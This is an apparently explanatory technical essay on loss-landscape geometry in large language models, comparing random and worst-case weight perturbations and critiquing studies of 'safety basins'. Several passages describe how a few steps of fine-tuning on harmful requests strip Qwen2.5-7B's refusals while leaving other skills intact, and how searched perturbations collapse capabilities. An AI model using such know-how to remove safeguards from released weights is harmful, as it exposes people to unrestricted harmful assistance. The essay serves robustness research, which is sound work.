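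Both quantities can now be estimated for very large models. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimate the spread of eigenvalues in language models with up to 100 billion parameters. They also find that common approximations, which ignore the curvature between blocks of parameters, can have errors about as large as the curvature itself. Perturbing one layer at a time could therefore miss a steep direction that combines several layers.

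### Why more random samples do not help

In two dimensions, a random direction has a 14% chance of having a cosine above 0.9 with the steepest one. In three dimensions, the chance is 5%. Sun and colleagues give the exact distribution for any d. The probability density of a cosine of size x is proportional to

$$(1-x^2)^{(d-3)/2}$$

When d is in the billions, this falls to almost nothing as soon as x is much larger than 1/√d.

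Drawing more random directions and keeping the best one barely helps. With seven billion parameters, the best of 100 random directions raises the loss by about 0.003% as much as the gradient direction does on a slope. The best of 100,000 reaches 0.005%, and the best of a billion reaches 0.007%. The chance that a single random direction reaches at least 10% is about one in 10^15,000,000.

At a minimum of the loss, random sampling does even worse at finding one steep direction, because that direction's contribution to the rise depends on the square of the cosine between it and the sampled direction. In the best of a billion draws, the steepest direction contributes about five billionths of the maximum rise. The gradient avoids this problem because one backward pass computes the slopes for all seven billion parameters.

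### What a test on random directions can establish

Random sampling is a good way to measure what most directions do. Chen and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples for Qwen2.5-7B and counted how often the safety score stayed at its best value. They used the Clopper–Pearson method, which converts such a count into a lower limit on the share of all directions that would pass. They report with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions pass at a noise level of σ = 0.01, and more than 65% at σ = 0.02. (Here σ corresponds to the plotted scale α.)

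The number of samples this test needs does not depend on d. A sample of 100,000 gives the same confidence about the share of harmless directions in two dimensions as in seven billion. A harmless result also limits how common steep directions can be. If 1% of the dimensions were all very steep, the part of a random direction lying in them would have about 10% of its full length, and the damage would probably show.

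The test cannot rule out a rare steep direction. Even if all 100,000 samples passed, the method would guarantee only that at least 99.995% of directions are harmless. Only about one in 10^1,520 directions has a cosine of at least 0.001 with the steepest one, so the test would almost certainly give the same result whether or not those directions destroyed the model. A high pass rate also doesn't show that fine-tuning is safe, because fine-tuning follows gradients rather than random noise.

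The noise level in this test is also unclear, because Chen and colleagues give σ as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another for the same safety guarantee. They also say the safety score stays constant along one random direction up to α = 0.001, which is hard to reconcile with most directions passing at 0.01.

### The theorems about inputs

The √d argument compares two directions but doesn't show that the worse one does serious harm, since both may be harmless if the gradient is tiny. Chen and colleagues explain the steep directions in language models by citing two theorems that show small, harmful perturbations exist. Both theorems assume random weights and concern perturbations to a network's inputs, not its parameters.

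Suppose a linear classifier computes f(x) = w·x for an input x with d entries and classifies x by the sign of f(x). If x has length √d and w is a random vector of length 1, then |f(x)| is typically about 1. Moving x a distance of about 1 along w, in the right direction, therefore changes the classification, and that distance is only 1/√d of the length of x. A random step of length 1 changes f by only about 1/√d. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) point out in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that in this linear case, no step much shorter than ‖x‖/√d is likely to change the classification.

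*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) extends the result to ReLU networks with several layers. The proof assumes Gaussian weights and a fixed number of layers, with each layer much narrower than the one before. For any nonzero input x, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, changes the sign of the output with probability approaching 1 as d grows. The main step in the proof is to show that the gradient stays large throughout a small ball around x. Few of the active neurons switch off inside this ball, so the output can't level off before it changes sign.

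They also tested networks of two to eight layers trained to tell even from odd handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. Each image had 784 pixels and a length of √784 = 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found a perturbation only a few units long that changed the network's answer. This is some evidence that the result holds after training, though only for small networks and inputs.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one gradient step is enough to change the answer of a random network with a single hidden layer. For an input of length √d, the output and the length of its gradient are both about 1, while the largest curvature is about 1/√d. The gradient therefore barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. The network behaves like the linear classifier over such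 distances, so a gradient step of length about 1 changes the answer.

For smooth activations, the proof covers widths up to almost exponential in d. For ReLU, it also requires the hidden layer to be somewhat wider than d. The paper leaves open the case of exponentially wide networks.

Later work extended these results to more types of network. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that for a broad range of activations, the perturbation needed shrinks toward zero relative to the input as the network grows. Daniely and Mehalel prove a one-step result for random convolutional networks with smooth activations, at the same distance of about ‖x‖/√d.

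### From inputs to trained parameters

In the linear classifier, the argument also applies to parameters, because w·x is symmetric in w and x. Moving w by about 1/√d along x, which is again 1/√d of the length of w, is enough to change the answer. However, the argument depends on w being random. If training had aligned w exactly with x, the output would be √d instead of about 1, and changing the answer would require moving w by its full length. Training can therefore remove the weakness, at least for one example in a linear model.

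A parameter perturbation also has to harm many examples at once. Suppose 10,000 examples have perpendicular loss gradients, each of length 1. Their average has length 0.01, so the best short step raises the average loss by 0.01ρ, rather than the ρ it would if the gradients all pointed the same way. A random step is still √d times weaker than the best one. In a real benchmark, the examples' gradients may point in more similar directions. In the random ReLU networks that Bubeck and colleagues study, one direction works for different inputs because moving along it pushes their outputs the same way.

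Chen and colleagues suggest that the worst direction may be more harmful in language models because they have so many parameters. The √d argument alone doesn't support this. Adding a billion unused parameters to a network would make random perturbations of a fixed length less harmful, because more of each perturbation would fall on parameters that have no effect, but it wouldn't change the worst case. The gap between random and worst-case damage can therefore grow just because random perturbations do less damage.

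In a landscape plot, the distance moved at a given α is α√d, so it grows with the number of parameters d. Where the gradient g dominates the change in loss, a random direction changes the loss by about α‖g‖₂ and the steepest direction by α√d‖g‖₂. If two models have gradients of equal norm, the one with 14 times as many parameters has a worst-case rise 3.7 times as large at the same α, even if it is no more fragile at a fixed distance.

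Fine-tuning offers more direct evidence that trained language models have directions in which a small change has a large effect. Chen and colleagues found that ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests broke down Qwen2.5-7B's refusals but left its other benchmark scores intact. They describe the distance that fine-tuning moves a large model's parameters as minimal, whereas a random perturbation of length about 84 left the safety score unchanged. However, the theory would have to explain a direction that removes all of a model's abilities, and the fine-tuning direction removed only one.

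### What theory says about parameters directly

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, study perturbations of the parameters themselves in very wide ReLU networks close to their random starting weights. If the perturbation of every weight matrix has a small enough spectral norm, the signals in the hidden layers change very little and only a small fraction of neurons switch on or off. With high probability, this holds for every perturbation within the limit, including the most damaging one.

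Steep directions can exist even when the hidden layers are stable, because stable hidden layers don't guarantee a stable output. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that perturbations within their limit can completely change the output and even fit the training data. Suppose the last hidden layer has 10,000 neurons, its signal has length 1, and the output weights are random numbers with a typical size of 1. The vector of output weights has length 100, and the output is typically about 1. A change of length 0.01 in the hidden signal can alter the output by 1 if it lines up with the output weights, but a random change of the same length alters it by only about 0.01. The √d argument therefore applies again inside the network, with the width in place of d.

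Allen-Zhu and colleagues also prove that within a still smaller limit, the output is almost a linear function of the weights, so it changes steadily rather than suddenly along the worst direction. This result can't be applied directly to a trained language model. The proofs cover fully connected, convolutional and residual networks but not attention, and they require the width to grow as a large power of the number of training examples and layers, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues concede may be impractical.

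### Measurements on trained image classifiers

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* shows how large the gap can be after training. Stutz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images altered by an attack, then measured its *robust loss*, the cross-entropy on attacked test images, before and after perturbing the parameters. They limited each layer's perturbation to a fraction ξ of that layer's length.

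Random perturbations with ξ = 0.5, which let each layer move by up to half its length, raised the robust loss by 1.21 on average. The worst-case perturbation, the most damaging result from ten restarts with ξ = 0.00075, raised it by 6.48. That is over five times the increase, with a size limit less than 1/600 as large.

Part of that damage may come from the inputs. The worst-case search changed the images and the parameters together, so each could adapt to the other. For the random perturbations, Stutz and colleagues drew the parameter change first and then attacked the images. They subtracted the robust loss of the unperturbed network in both cases, but this doesn't separate the effect of the parameters from that of the joint search. The experiment is still strong evidence of a large gap between worst-case and random perturbations.

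They repeated the measurements on networks trained with many other methods. The average rise under random perturbations correlated with robust loss at 0.85, compared with 0.54 for the worst-case rise. They explain the difference by the worst-case measure's greater sensitivity to ξ, which makes it harder to compare across training methods. The worst-case results also became more scattered at larger ξ. Retraining the same network changed its worst-case rise from 6.49 to 5.1, and they attribute the scatter to differences in training rather than to the random restarts. Searches that fall short of the true maximum by different amounts could add further noise.

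The two measures can also rank networks differently, as a few of their results show:

| Training method | Rise, random (ξ = 0.5) | Rise, searched (ξ = 0.00075) | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 1.21 | 6.48 | 62.8% |
| Limiting the size of weights | 0.41 | 4.57 | 56.5% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 0.57 | 2.25 | 56.7% |
| AutoAugment, which varies the training images | 0.49 | 0.69 | 54.0% |
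| Adding unlabelled images | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9% |

Limiting the weights produced a network that was flatter than the TRADES network on average but twice as sharp in the worst case. The networks in this comparison have the same basic architecture and about the same number of parameters, yet their worst-case rises differ by a factor of nine. Retraining the same network changes the rise far less, so the training method can strongly affect how steep the worst direction is, even when d stays about the same.

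## The collapse measured in large language models

Chen and colleagues searched for worst-case perturbations in three open language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an eight-billion-parameter model from Mistral. They tested the models on four benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks that are marked by running the code. AdvBench is the set of harmful requests mentioned earlier, and a model scores well on it by refusing them.

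The paper first appeared in May 2025 as *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, and the ICLR machine-learning conference published it in 2026 under the "Basin-Like" title. The results on fine-tuning changed as the paper went through several versions.

### Random directions

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, had already added random perturbations to the weights of popular open models. Small perturbations left a model's safety intact, but beyond a certain size its safety dropped sharply. The paper calls the region where safety stays intact a *safety basin*. In their tests, general ability was instead highest at the original parameters and declined gradually as the perturbation grew.

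They also found that the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, strongly affects safety. The protection it gives carries over to perturbed copies of the model inside the basin.

Chen and colleagues extended the idea to other abilities. In their account, pre-training creates a wide basin for basic language ability, and fine-tuning creates basins inside it for specific abilities such as mathematics, coding and safety. A random perturbation could then take a model out of its coding basin but leave it able to write fluent text.

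Their coding scores for Qwen2.5-7B show how wide one of these basins is:

| Plotted scale α | ℓ2 distance | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 125 | about 0.88 |
| 0.0030 | 251 | 0.80 |
| 0.0045 | 376 | 0.54 |
| 0.0060 | 502 | 0 |

The model tolerates quite large changes. For a parameter of 0.02, a noise standard deviation of 0.0015 is 7.5% of its value, and the noise is added to all seven billion parameters at once. But the score falls gradually at the edge of the basin. The perturbation that reduces it to zero is four times as long as one that still leaves it near its peak. Peng and colleagues' gradual decline may therefore be closer to Chen and colleagues' basin than the two descriptions suggest.

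Different random directions gave Chen and colleagues nearly identical curves, which is why they call the result the "most-case" landscape. High dimension can explain the similarity. Near a minimum, moving by αδ raises the loss by about ½α²δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian and the entries of δ are Gaussian. The standard deviation of this rise, as a fraction of its average, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

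where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of H. If k directions are equally curved and the rest are flat, the fraction is √(2/k). With a million curved directions, the rise differs by only about 0.14% from one random δ to another.

This pattern can fail when some eigenvalues are negative, because they shrink the sum in the denominator but not the squares in the numerator. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) reports that across 8,000 random directions in Qwen3-8B, the estimated curvature took both signs and varied over eight orders of magnitude. The loss was computed on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

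Some of that variation could be numerical error. The usual three-point estimate compares the loss at θ with the losses a short step ε away on either side, then divides the result by ε². The experiment used ε = 0.0001, so an error of 0.001 in one of the outer losses would change the estimated curvature by 100,000. The estimates are still a reason to plot the loss as well as the benchmark score, which can stay flat while the loss rises and falls.

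### Wider basins in larger models

Chen and colleagues also found that larger models have wider basins in α, a sign that they tolerate more noise per parameter. Unused parameters do not explain this result. They make random noise of a fixed length less harmful, but at a fixed α the amount of noise per parameter does not depend on the number of parameters, so adding unused ones does not change the curve.

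The scale of the weights could explain part of the effect, because the same noise changes larger weights by a smaller proportion. Comparing basin widths is therefore more informative when the typical size of each model's weights is known.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) provides independent evidence that a larger model can tolerate a lot of noise. The paper studies *unlearning*, which tries to remove selected knowledge from a model. As a control, it adds Gaussian noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct but not to the attention layers. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 moved the parameters a distance of about 404. Afterwards, accuracy on the knowledge to be removed was 0.562, compared with 0.583 for the reference model, and the MMLU score was 0.740.

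An unlearning method called FRP moved the same model a similar distance, 443, and left it with an MMLU score of 0.668. The noise was larger than the perturbation that cut Qwen2.5-7B's coding score to 0.54, yet it did little harm. That fits the claim about larger models, but the two experiments also added noise to different layers and used different kinds of benchmarks. Writing a working program takes many correct tokens in a row, while answering a multiple-choice question takes only one.

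### The search objective

In the notation of a landscape plot, the worst-case problem is

$$\delta_{\text{worst}}=\underset{\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt d}{\arg\max}\; L(\theta+\alpha\delta)$$

Chen and colleagues solve it approximately with stochastic gradient descent and project δ back to a fixed length as they go.

The length √d matches that of the Gaussian random directions almost exactly, so at any α the random and worst-case perturbations move the model the same distance. For seven billion parameters, the random directions have a length of about 83,666, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

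The two perturbations have the same length but can be distributed differently over the parameters. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all of them, while a worst-case perturbation of length √d can have most of its length in one layer or a few thousand weights. At α = 0.0005, the total distance is 42. If the search spread all of it evenly over a million parameters, each would move by 0.042, about twice the size of a parameter of 0.02. The worst-case curve therefore shows the combined effect of choosing which parameters to move and in which direction.

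### The worst-case result

Along the directions the search found, the curves for every model and every benchmark reached their maximum loss at the smallest plotted scale. Such a curve is a *cliff*. Random directions gave a basin instead, where Qwen2.5-7B's coding score was still near its peak at α = 0.0015.

If the worst-case plot starts at the same α as the published random scores, 0.0005, the collapse happens within a distance of 42. Along a random direction, the coding score reaches zero at a distance of 502, so the worst direction is at least about 12 times as damaging by this measure. This is close to the tenfold difference that Sun and colleagues found in ResNet-34. The true ratio for Qwen2.5-7B could be far higher, because the worst-case curve has no points at shorter distances.

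There is good reason to believe that such directions exist, even without this search. Zeroing OLMo-1B's two super weights wrecks that model while moving its parameters a distance of at most 1.2. A search that can adjust billions of parameters over a distance of 42 has much more freedom, so it would be surprising if it found nothing harmful. But the super weights are in a different model, and their effect doesn't show the shape of the curve in Qwen2.5-7B.

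### Missing settings

Chen and colleagues do not specify the surrogate loss, data, number of steps or step size for their search, even in the appendix on experimental settings. Their paper has no link to code, whereas Peng and colleagues released the code for their random perturbations.

The omitted step count and step size matter least for the main result, because a poor search can only understate the worst case. They matter more for estimating how small a harmful perturbation can be and for comparing the three models. A model on which the search worked badly would look more robust than it is.

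Without knowing the data, we can't tell whether a single perturbation ruins all four benchmarks or whether each benchmark has its own. A single perturbation that destroys arithmetic, coding, general knowledge and refusals together would suggest that these abilities share a vulnerable component, such as a normalisation layer or a super weight. Four separate perturbations could each exploit something specific to one task. A simple test would be to apply the perturbation found on one benchmark and score the model on the other three.

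If the search used the same questions as the plot, some of the loss could also be specific to those questions. This is less likely to fully explain a complete collapse, because a model that can no longer write a working function will probably fail on new programming tasks too.

The surrogate loss affects what kind of failure the search finds. Maximising cross-entropy on correct answers favours any change that makes those answers improbable, including one that turns the output into nonsense. On AdvBench, a loss that lowers the probability of refusals could likewise produce a model that responds to harmful requests with nonsense instead of refusing or helping.

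### The length of the perturbation

The description of the projection is a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues constrain δ to length √d but then describe "projecting" it "to unity", a length of 1. For seven billion parameters, the two lengths differ by a factor of about 84,000.

"Unity" might loosely describe a perturbation whose entries have a root-mean-square size of 1. Its length would then be √d, which is consistent with the description. Or the search may have kept δ at length 1, with δ scaled up to length √d only for the plot. The search would then have looked for the worst direction much closer to the original model than the plotted points are. That direction might not be the worst one at those points, but the damage measured there would still be real.

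It is unlikely that δ also had length 1 in the plot. If it did, the model would have moved only 0.0005 at α = 0.0005, and the loss would need an average slope of 10,000 to rise by 5 over that distance. Spread evenly across the parameters, the perturbation would change each one by 0.000000006, and 16-bit rounding would erase most of it.

A bug in the code is also possible, and readers can't rule it out from the paper. A long enough perturbation in any direction destroys the model. If a scaling error made the worst-case perturbations 12 times too long, the first plotted point would be at a distance of about 500, where even random noise brings Qwen2.5-7B's coding score to zero. The curve would then drop sharply even if the search had found no especially harmful direction.

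Nothing in the results suggests such an error, and the super weights make a genuine collapse plausible. But two short checks would rule out the error. The first, already suggested as a safeguard against rounding errors, is to measure the actual distance between the perturbed and original parameters. The second is to run a random direction through the same projection and plotting code and confirm that it reproduces the basin.

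### How far fine-tuning moves a model

Chen and colleagues then compared the basin in these curves with the distance that fine-tuning moves a model's parameters. They put the basin's size at about 251, which corresponds to α = 0.003. Fine-tuning on Alpaca with a learning rate of 0.00001 moved the parameters by 3.14, about 1/80 of the basin's size, and fine-tuning on AdvBench moved them by 0.071, about 1/3,500.

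They argue that benign fine-tuning should preserve a model's earlier abilities as long as it stays inside the basin. But the basin's size was measured along random directions, and it gives little protection along some others. The AdvBench run broke the model's refusals while staying about 44 times closer to the original model than the Alpaca run did. A short distance alone therefore can't make fine-tuning safe, even though the Alpaca distance seems to leave a large safety margin. Whatever protects earlier abilities during benign fine-tuning must depend on its direction as well as its distance.

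Peng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning compromises safety by dragging the model away from its safety basin. The same comparison complicates this explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B, a random perturbation of length 84 leaves the safety score unchanged. A model that has moved 0.071 is therefore still very close to the centre of the basin, relative to the basin's width in random directions, yet it has lost its safety. The basin picture holds only if the edge is more than a thousand times closer in some directions than in most others.

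The width of the basin is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights have been released. Peng and colleagues propose a metric called VISAGE, which measures the risk from fine-tuning by probing the safety landscape around a model. Such a metric may still be useful for comparing models if those with wide basins also tend to resist fine-tuning. Researchers have to test whether they do, because a wide basin doesn't guarantee it.

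### Whether harmful fine-tuning follows the worst direction

In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmful requests destroyed all of a model's capabilities. In the final version, they reported that it destroyed safety but left the other capabilities intact. Yet the published abstract and the one on the conference's website, under the title *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, still describe this kind of fine-tuning as moving along "the nearly worst-case directions" and so "rapidly degrading model capabilities".

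The claim fitted the first version's results better. In that version, harmful fine-tuning wiped out every ability, just as the worst-case perturbations did, which naturally suggested that the two directions were similar. In the final results, fine-tuning leaves the scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact, so its direction is clearly not close to the worst one for those abilities, at least over the distance that fine-tuning covers.

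The claim could still hold for safety alone. Fine-tuning on harmful requests makes compliant answers more likely, and a worst-case search on safety would make refusals less likely. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so raising the chance that a reply opens with "Sure" leaves less for "Sorry", and the two gradients probably point partly in the same direction. They needn't be identical, because fine-tuning moves probability from refusals to particular harmful answers, while a search that only penalises refusals can move it to any other output.

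Chen and colleagues do not report the angle between the fine-tuning direction and the direction their search found, which would be the most direct evidence. The distances they do report, 84 for harmless noise and 0.071 for harmful fine-tuning, are only weak evidence. They imply that the fine-tuning direction is at least 1,200 times as effective as a random one, but in seven billion dimensions such a direction may still be far from the worst case. On a slope, the gradient direction is about 84,000 times as effective as a typical random direction, so a direction about 89 degrees from the gradient (a cosine of 0.014) would already be 1,200 times as effective as a random one.

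The harmful fine-tuning direction is therefore very far from random, but it may or may not be close to the worst one. Measuring the cosine between the two would help, but a low value would not refute the claim, because a model can have many steep directions perpendicular to one another. Comparing the damage at the same distance would be more informative. Researchers could search for the worst-case perturbation to refusals within a radius of 0.071 and check how much further it lowers the safety score than fine-tuning does. If both perturbations remove nearly all refusals, they could shrink the radius until one of them no longer does so.

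Such a test would have to use the same measure of safety for both perturbations and check that each model still writes coherent text. Otherwise the search could outperform the attack just by making the model's text incoherent. An attacker who wants useful answers would avoid that, so "worst-case" would mean something different for the search than for the attacker.

### Related experiments

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Chen and colleagues' worst-case search. Kalra and colleagues cite the paper and measure curvature in models of similar size, but their measure, critical sharpness, is taken along the direction of the training update, so it can't show whether a collapse occurs in the worst direction.

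*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) plots the loss of LLaMA-3 8B over a grid spanned by two directions calculated from gradients, using only the attention and feed-forward layers. The experiment used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. In both models compared, the loss rises abruptly at similar positions along each direction.

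These plots show the loss itself, so the cliffs do not depend on a benchmark that marks answers right or wrong. They support the general claim that gradients lead to steep directions in language models. They don't show how much further a search of many steps could go. We also can't compare the position of these cliffs with the first point in Chen and colleagues' plots, because the plots don't share a common scale for distance.

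*A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution* (2026) examines versions of Qwen 3.5 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 after different kinds of training. The base versions had a high top Hessian eigenvalue and a cliff-like landscape in the sharpest direction. Versions trained with chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, had a lower top eigenvalue and a basin-like landscape that looked much flatter in that direction.

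Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, gave less consistent results. It left Qwen 3.5 with what the paper calls a ravine-like landscape and Llama 3.2 with a basin. Even in Llama, the chain-of-thought versions had lower top eigenvalues than the fine-tuned one.

A basin in the sharpest direction does not necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues, who describe worst-case directions as "consistently sharp and detrimental". The top eigenvalue measures curvature right next to the trained parameters, while a search over a distance of 42 can find a cliff that begins further out. The plots may also cover very different distances. The comparison does suggest that training can change the steepness of the sharpest direction in a language model, as Stutz and colleagues found with image classifiers.

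Researchers could test the search more strictly on a small language model, because they can calculate its top eigenvalue directly. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* does this for Pythia-14m, which has 14 million parameters, to check a sharpness estimate designed for models with billions. The estimate tracked the true value closely throughout pre-training. Researchers could check a worst-case search in the same way. At a small radius, the increase in loss it finds should match the increase predicted from the gradient and the largest eigenvalues. A search that falls well short of that on 14 million parameters is unlikely to do better on seven billion.

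## Why the measured drop looks abrupt

In Chen and colleagues' worst-case plots, every benchmark goes from its best value to its worst between the trained model at α = 0 and the next plotted point. A model that fails suddenly would produce this curve, but so could one that fails gradually, depending on the scoring method, the spacing of the plotted points, the choice of direction and the rescaling of the results.

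### Right-or-wrong scoring

Suppose a program works only if the model gets 100 tokens in a row right, and each token has the same independent chance of being right. If that chance falls from 99% to 95%, the average loss per token rises only from 0.01 to 0.05, but the benchmark score, which is the share of programs that work, falls from 37% to 0.6%.

Long answers bring the collapse closer to the trained model. If the rate of wrong tokens grows with the square of the distance, an answer 100 times as long fails at a tenth of the distance. But the drop would be equally sharp in relative terms for any long answer, with the score falling from 90% to 10% while the distance grows 4.7-fold. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score in a random direction falls from 90% to 10% of its peak while the distance grows only about 1.9-fold, from roughly 250 to 480, so something other than answer length must make that drop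 sharper.

One candidate is greedy decoding, in which a model always outputs its most probable token. Peng and colleagues generated the answers for their safety tests this way. Under greedy decoding, a perturbation has no visible effect until a wrong token overtakes the right one. Suppose the right token leads its only rival by 5 logits, and a perturbation adds a Gaussian error to this lead, independently for each token:

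| Standard deviation of the error | Average loss per token | Wrong tokens | Success on 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.011 | 0.00003% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.019 | 0.04% | 96% |
| 2.0 | 0.038 | 0.6% | 54% |
| 2.5 | 0.071 | 2.3% | 10% |
| 3.0 | 0.12 | 4.8% | 0.7% |

The score falls from 90% to 10% while the error grows only about 1.5-fold, and the average loss rises smoothly throughout. In a real model, the leads vary between tokens, which would make the fall more gradual. A flat basin with a steep edge can still arise without any sudden change inside the model.

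Peng and colleagues tested 80 harmful requests and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain key phrases. If a model opens its refusals in much the same way and with similar confidence, most of them will flip at similar distances, which may be why safety scores drop so sharply. Arithmetic or coding problems vary more in difficulty, so their failures should be more spread out.

Matching key phrases also causes errors. Peng and colleagues noticed that the pre-trained LLaMA2-7B, which has no safety training, sometimes repeated its system prompt, and the detector counted this as a refusal. Nonsense would count as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrases, though they found that perturbed models with high attack rates still wrote fluent text. They also found a basin on two sets of requests when they used Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe,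 so the basin is not an artifact of the phrase list. But both methods label each reply one way or the other, so neither can show the probability of a refusal gradually shrinking.

Small test sets also add jumps. In one jailbreak experiment, Peng and colleagues had only six prompts designed to break LLaMA2-7B-chat, and four worked on the unperturbed model. Each prompt that starts or stops working changes the attack success rate by 17 percentage points.

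The choice of threshold also determines how wide a basin appears to be. *AsFT* (2025), a paper on preserving safety during fine-tuning, defines a safety basin as the set of perturbations along two random directions that keep a harmfulness measure at or below a chosen threshold. If we apply the same idea to Qwen2.5-7B's coding scores, a threshold of 0.8 puts the edge of the basin at a distance of 251, and a threshold of 0.5 puts it just beyond 376.

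### Likelihood scores and semantic stability

A likelihood score avoids these thresholds by using the probability that the model gives to a reference answer. Chen and colleagues find that likelihood scores give a smooth curve instead of a basin. They use this to explain why Peng and colleagues, whose benchmark they say relied on likelihoods, saw general ability decline gradually. Chen and colleagues' own benchmarks score the text that a model generates.

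Peng and colleagues had instead concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety, based on LLaMA2-7B-chat's results in three MMLU subjects (abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy). Their plot shows accuracy, which can decline gradually even though each answer is marked right or wrong, because each question requires a single choice among four options and different questions flip at different distances. Their safety score, which was based on whole generated replies, dropped abruptly. Chen and colleagues' explanation fits both results, and it also accounts for the basins they found in mathematics and coding. Scoring the same perturbed models on both single choices and whole replies would be a cleaner test than comparing the two papers, which also differ in their models and in how they scale perturbations.

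If the likelihood curve is smooth, one could object that the model deteriorates steadily inside the basin and that coarse scoring hides it. Chen and colleagues reply that a noisy model words its answer differently but keeps the meaning, which they call *semantic stability*. Their argument is sound in principle. Suppose noise lowers the probability of a model's usual refusal from 90% to 10% but raises the combined probability of other refusals from 9% to 88%. The cross-entropy against the usual wording rises from 0.11 to 2.30, but the chance of a refusal falls only from 99% to 98%.

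Their evidence for semantic stability is thin, however. It consists of one prompt, tested under random noise at α = 0.01, which is a distance of about 837 for seven billion parameters. The model still refuses at that scale, but Qwen2.5-7B's coding score already reaches zero at α = 0.006. One refusal can therefore keep its meaning under heavy noise, but the example doesn't show that other abilities survive it, or how many other refusals would.

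Semantic stability also does little to explain the worst-case curve. It explains how a score can stay flat while the likelihood changes, but this curve has no visible flat part. Rewording can't explain the collapse either, at least in coding, because a program that passes its tests counts as correct however the model writes it.

A likelihood curve along the worst-case direction would be more useful. If the curve rose gradually over the distances where the score fell from its peak to zero, right-or-wrong scoring would explain much of the apparent steepness. A jump over the same short distance would mean that the model itself had changed abruptly.

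### The first plotted point

If the points on the worst-case plot for Qwen2.5-7B have the same spacing as the published random scores, the first point after zero is at α = 0.0005, an ℓ2 distance of about 42. That is nearly 600 times the 0.071 that Chen and colleagues measured for fine-tuning on AdvBench. In that case, the plot shows that the model collapses somewhere before a distance of 42, but not where or how steeply.

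Even a gradual decline could look abrupt on this plot. Suppose the coding score fell in the worst direction as it does in a random one, but over one twelfth of the distance. It would be about 0.88 at a distance of 10, 0.80 at 21, 0.54 at 31 and zero at 42. The plot would show only the perfect score at the start and the zero at 42, joined by a straight line. The slope of that line depends on the spacing between measurements. If the model had also scored zero at a distance of 21, adding a point there would make the line look twice as steep.

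The points may be even further apart. In the first version of the paper, the random plot for Qwen2.5-7B extends to α = 0.01 on each side, while the worst-case plot extends to 0.03. If both plots have the same number of points, the first worst-case point is at α = 0.0015, a distance of about 125. Random noise of that length leaves the coding score near 0.88, so the worst direction would still be far more damaging than a random one, but the plot would show only that it is at least four times as damaging, rather than 12 times.

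The same caution applies to Peng and colleagues' step-like safety curves. They used 20 steps on each axis and measured distance as a fraction of each layer's length. On an axis from −0.5 to 0.5, neighbouring points are about 5% of each layer's length apart. A decline spread across the gap between two neighbouring points would still look like an abrupt drop.

### One direction at every distance

A landscape plot follows one fixed direction, but the most damaging direction can change with distance. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues search for the δ that maximises L(θ + bδ), where b scales the perturbation during the search. They state that b helps find δ but "does not affect the final direction".

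The worst direction is the same for every b if the loss is linear or exactly quadratic around a minimum, but it changes with b when slope and curvature both matter.

For example, suppose moving two parameters by x and y raises the loss by x + 50y². Up to a distance of 0.01, the worst direction is straight along x, where the loss has a slope. Beyond that, curvature makes it increasingly worthwhile to move along y. At a distance of 0.1, the worst direction is 84 degrees away from x. The table compares the worst rise at each distance with the rise along a direction found at one distance and reused at the others:

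| Distance | Worst rise | Direction found at 0.01 | Direction found at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00015 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.100 | 0.505 |

The direction found at 0.01 misses 80% of the possible damage at 0.1. The direction found at 0.1 misses 85% of the possible damage at 0.001, so its curve starts too low and then rises too abruptly. A curve measured along one direction can never lie above the true worst-case curve, but it can have a different shape.

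The published objective contains the plotted scale α instead of b, so, read literally, it defines a separate worst direction for each point on the plot. If Chen and colleagues instead reused one direction, the first plotted point still shows real damage, but measuring at more closely spaced points along that direction might overestimate the distance to the edge.

The plots also include negative values of α, which move the model in the opposite direction along δ. The search raises the loss only on the positive side. If the loss were a simple slope, moving the opposite way would lower it, but according to the caption, all the curves reach their maximum loss at the smallest scale, apparently on both sides. So at these distances, the damage probably depends on curvature or on more complicated changes in the network.

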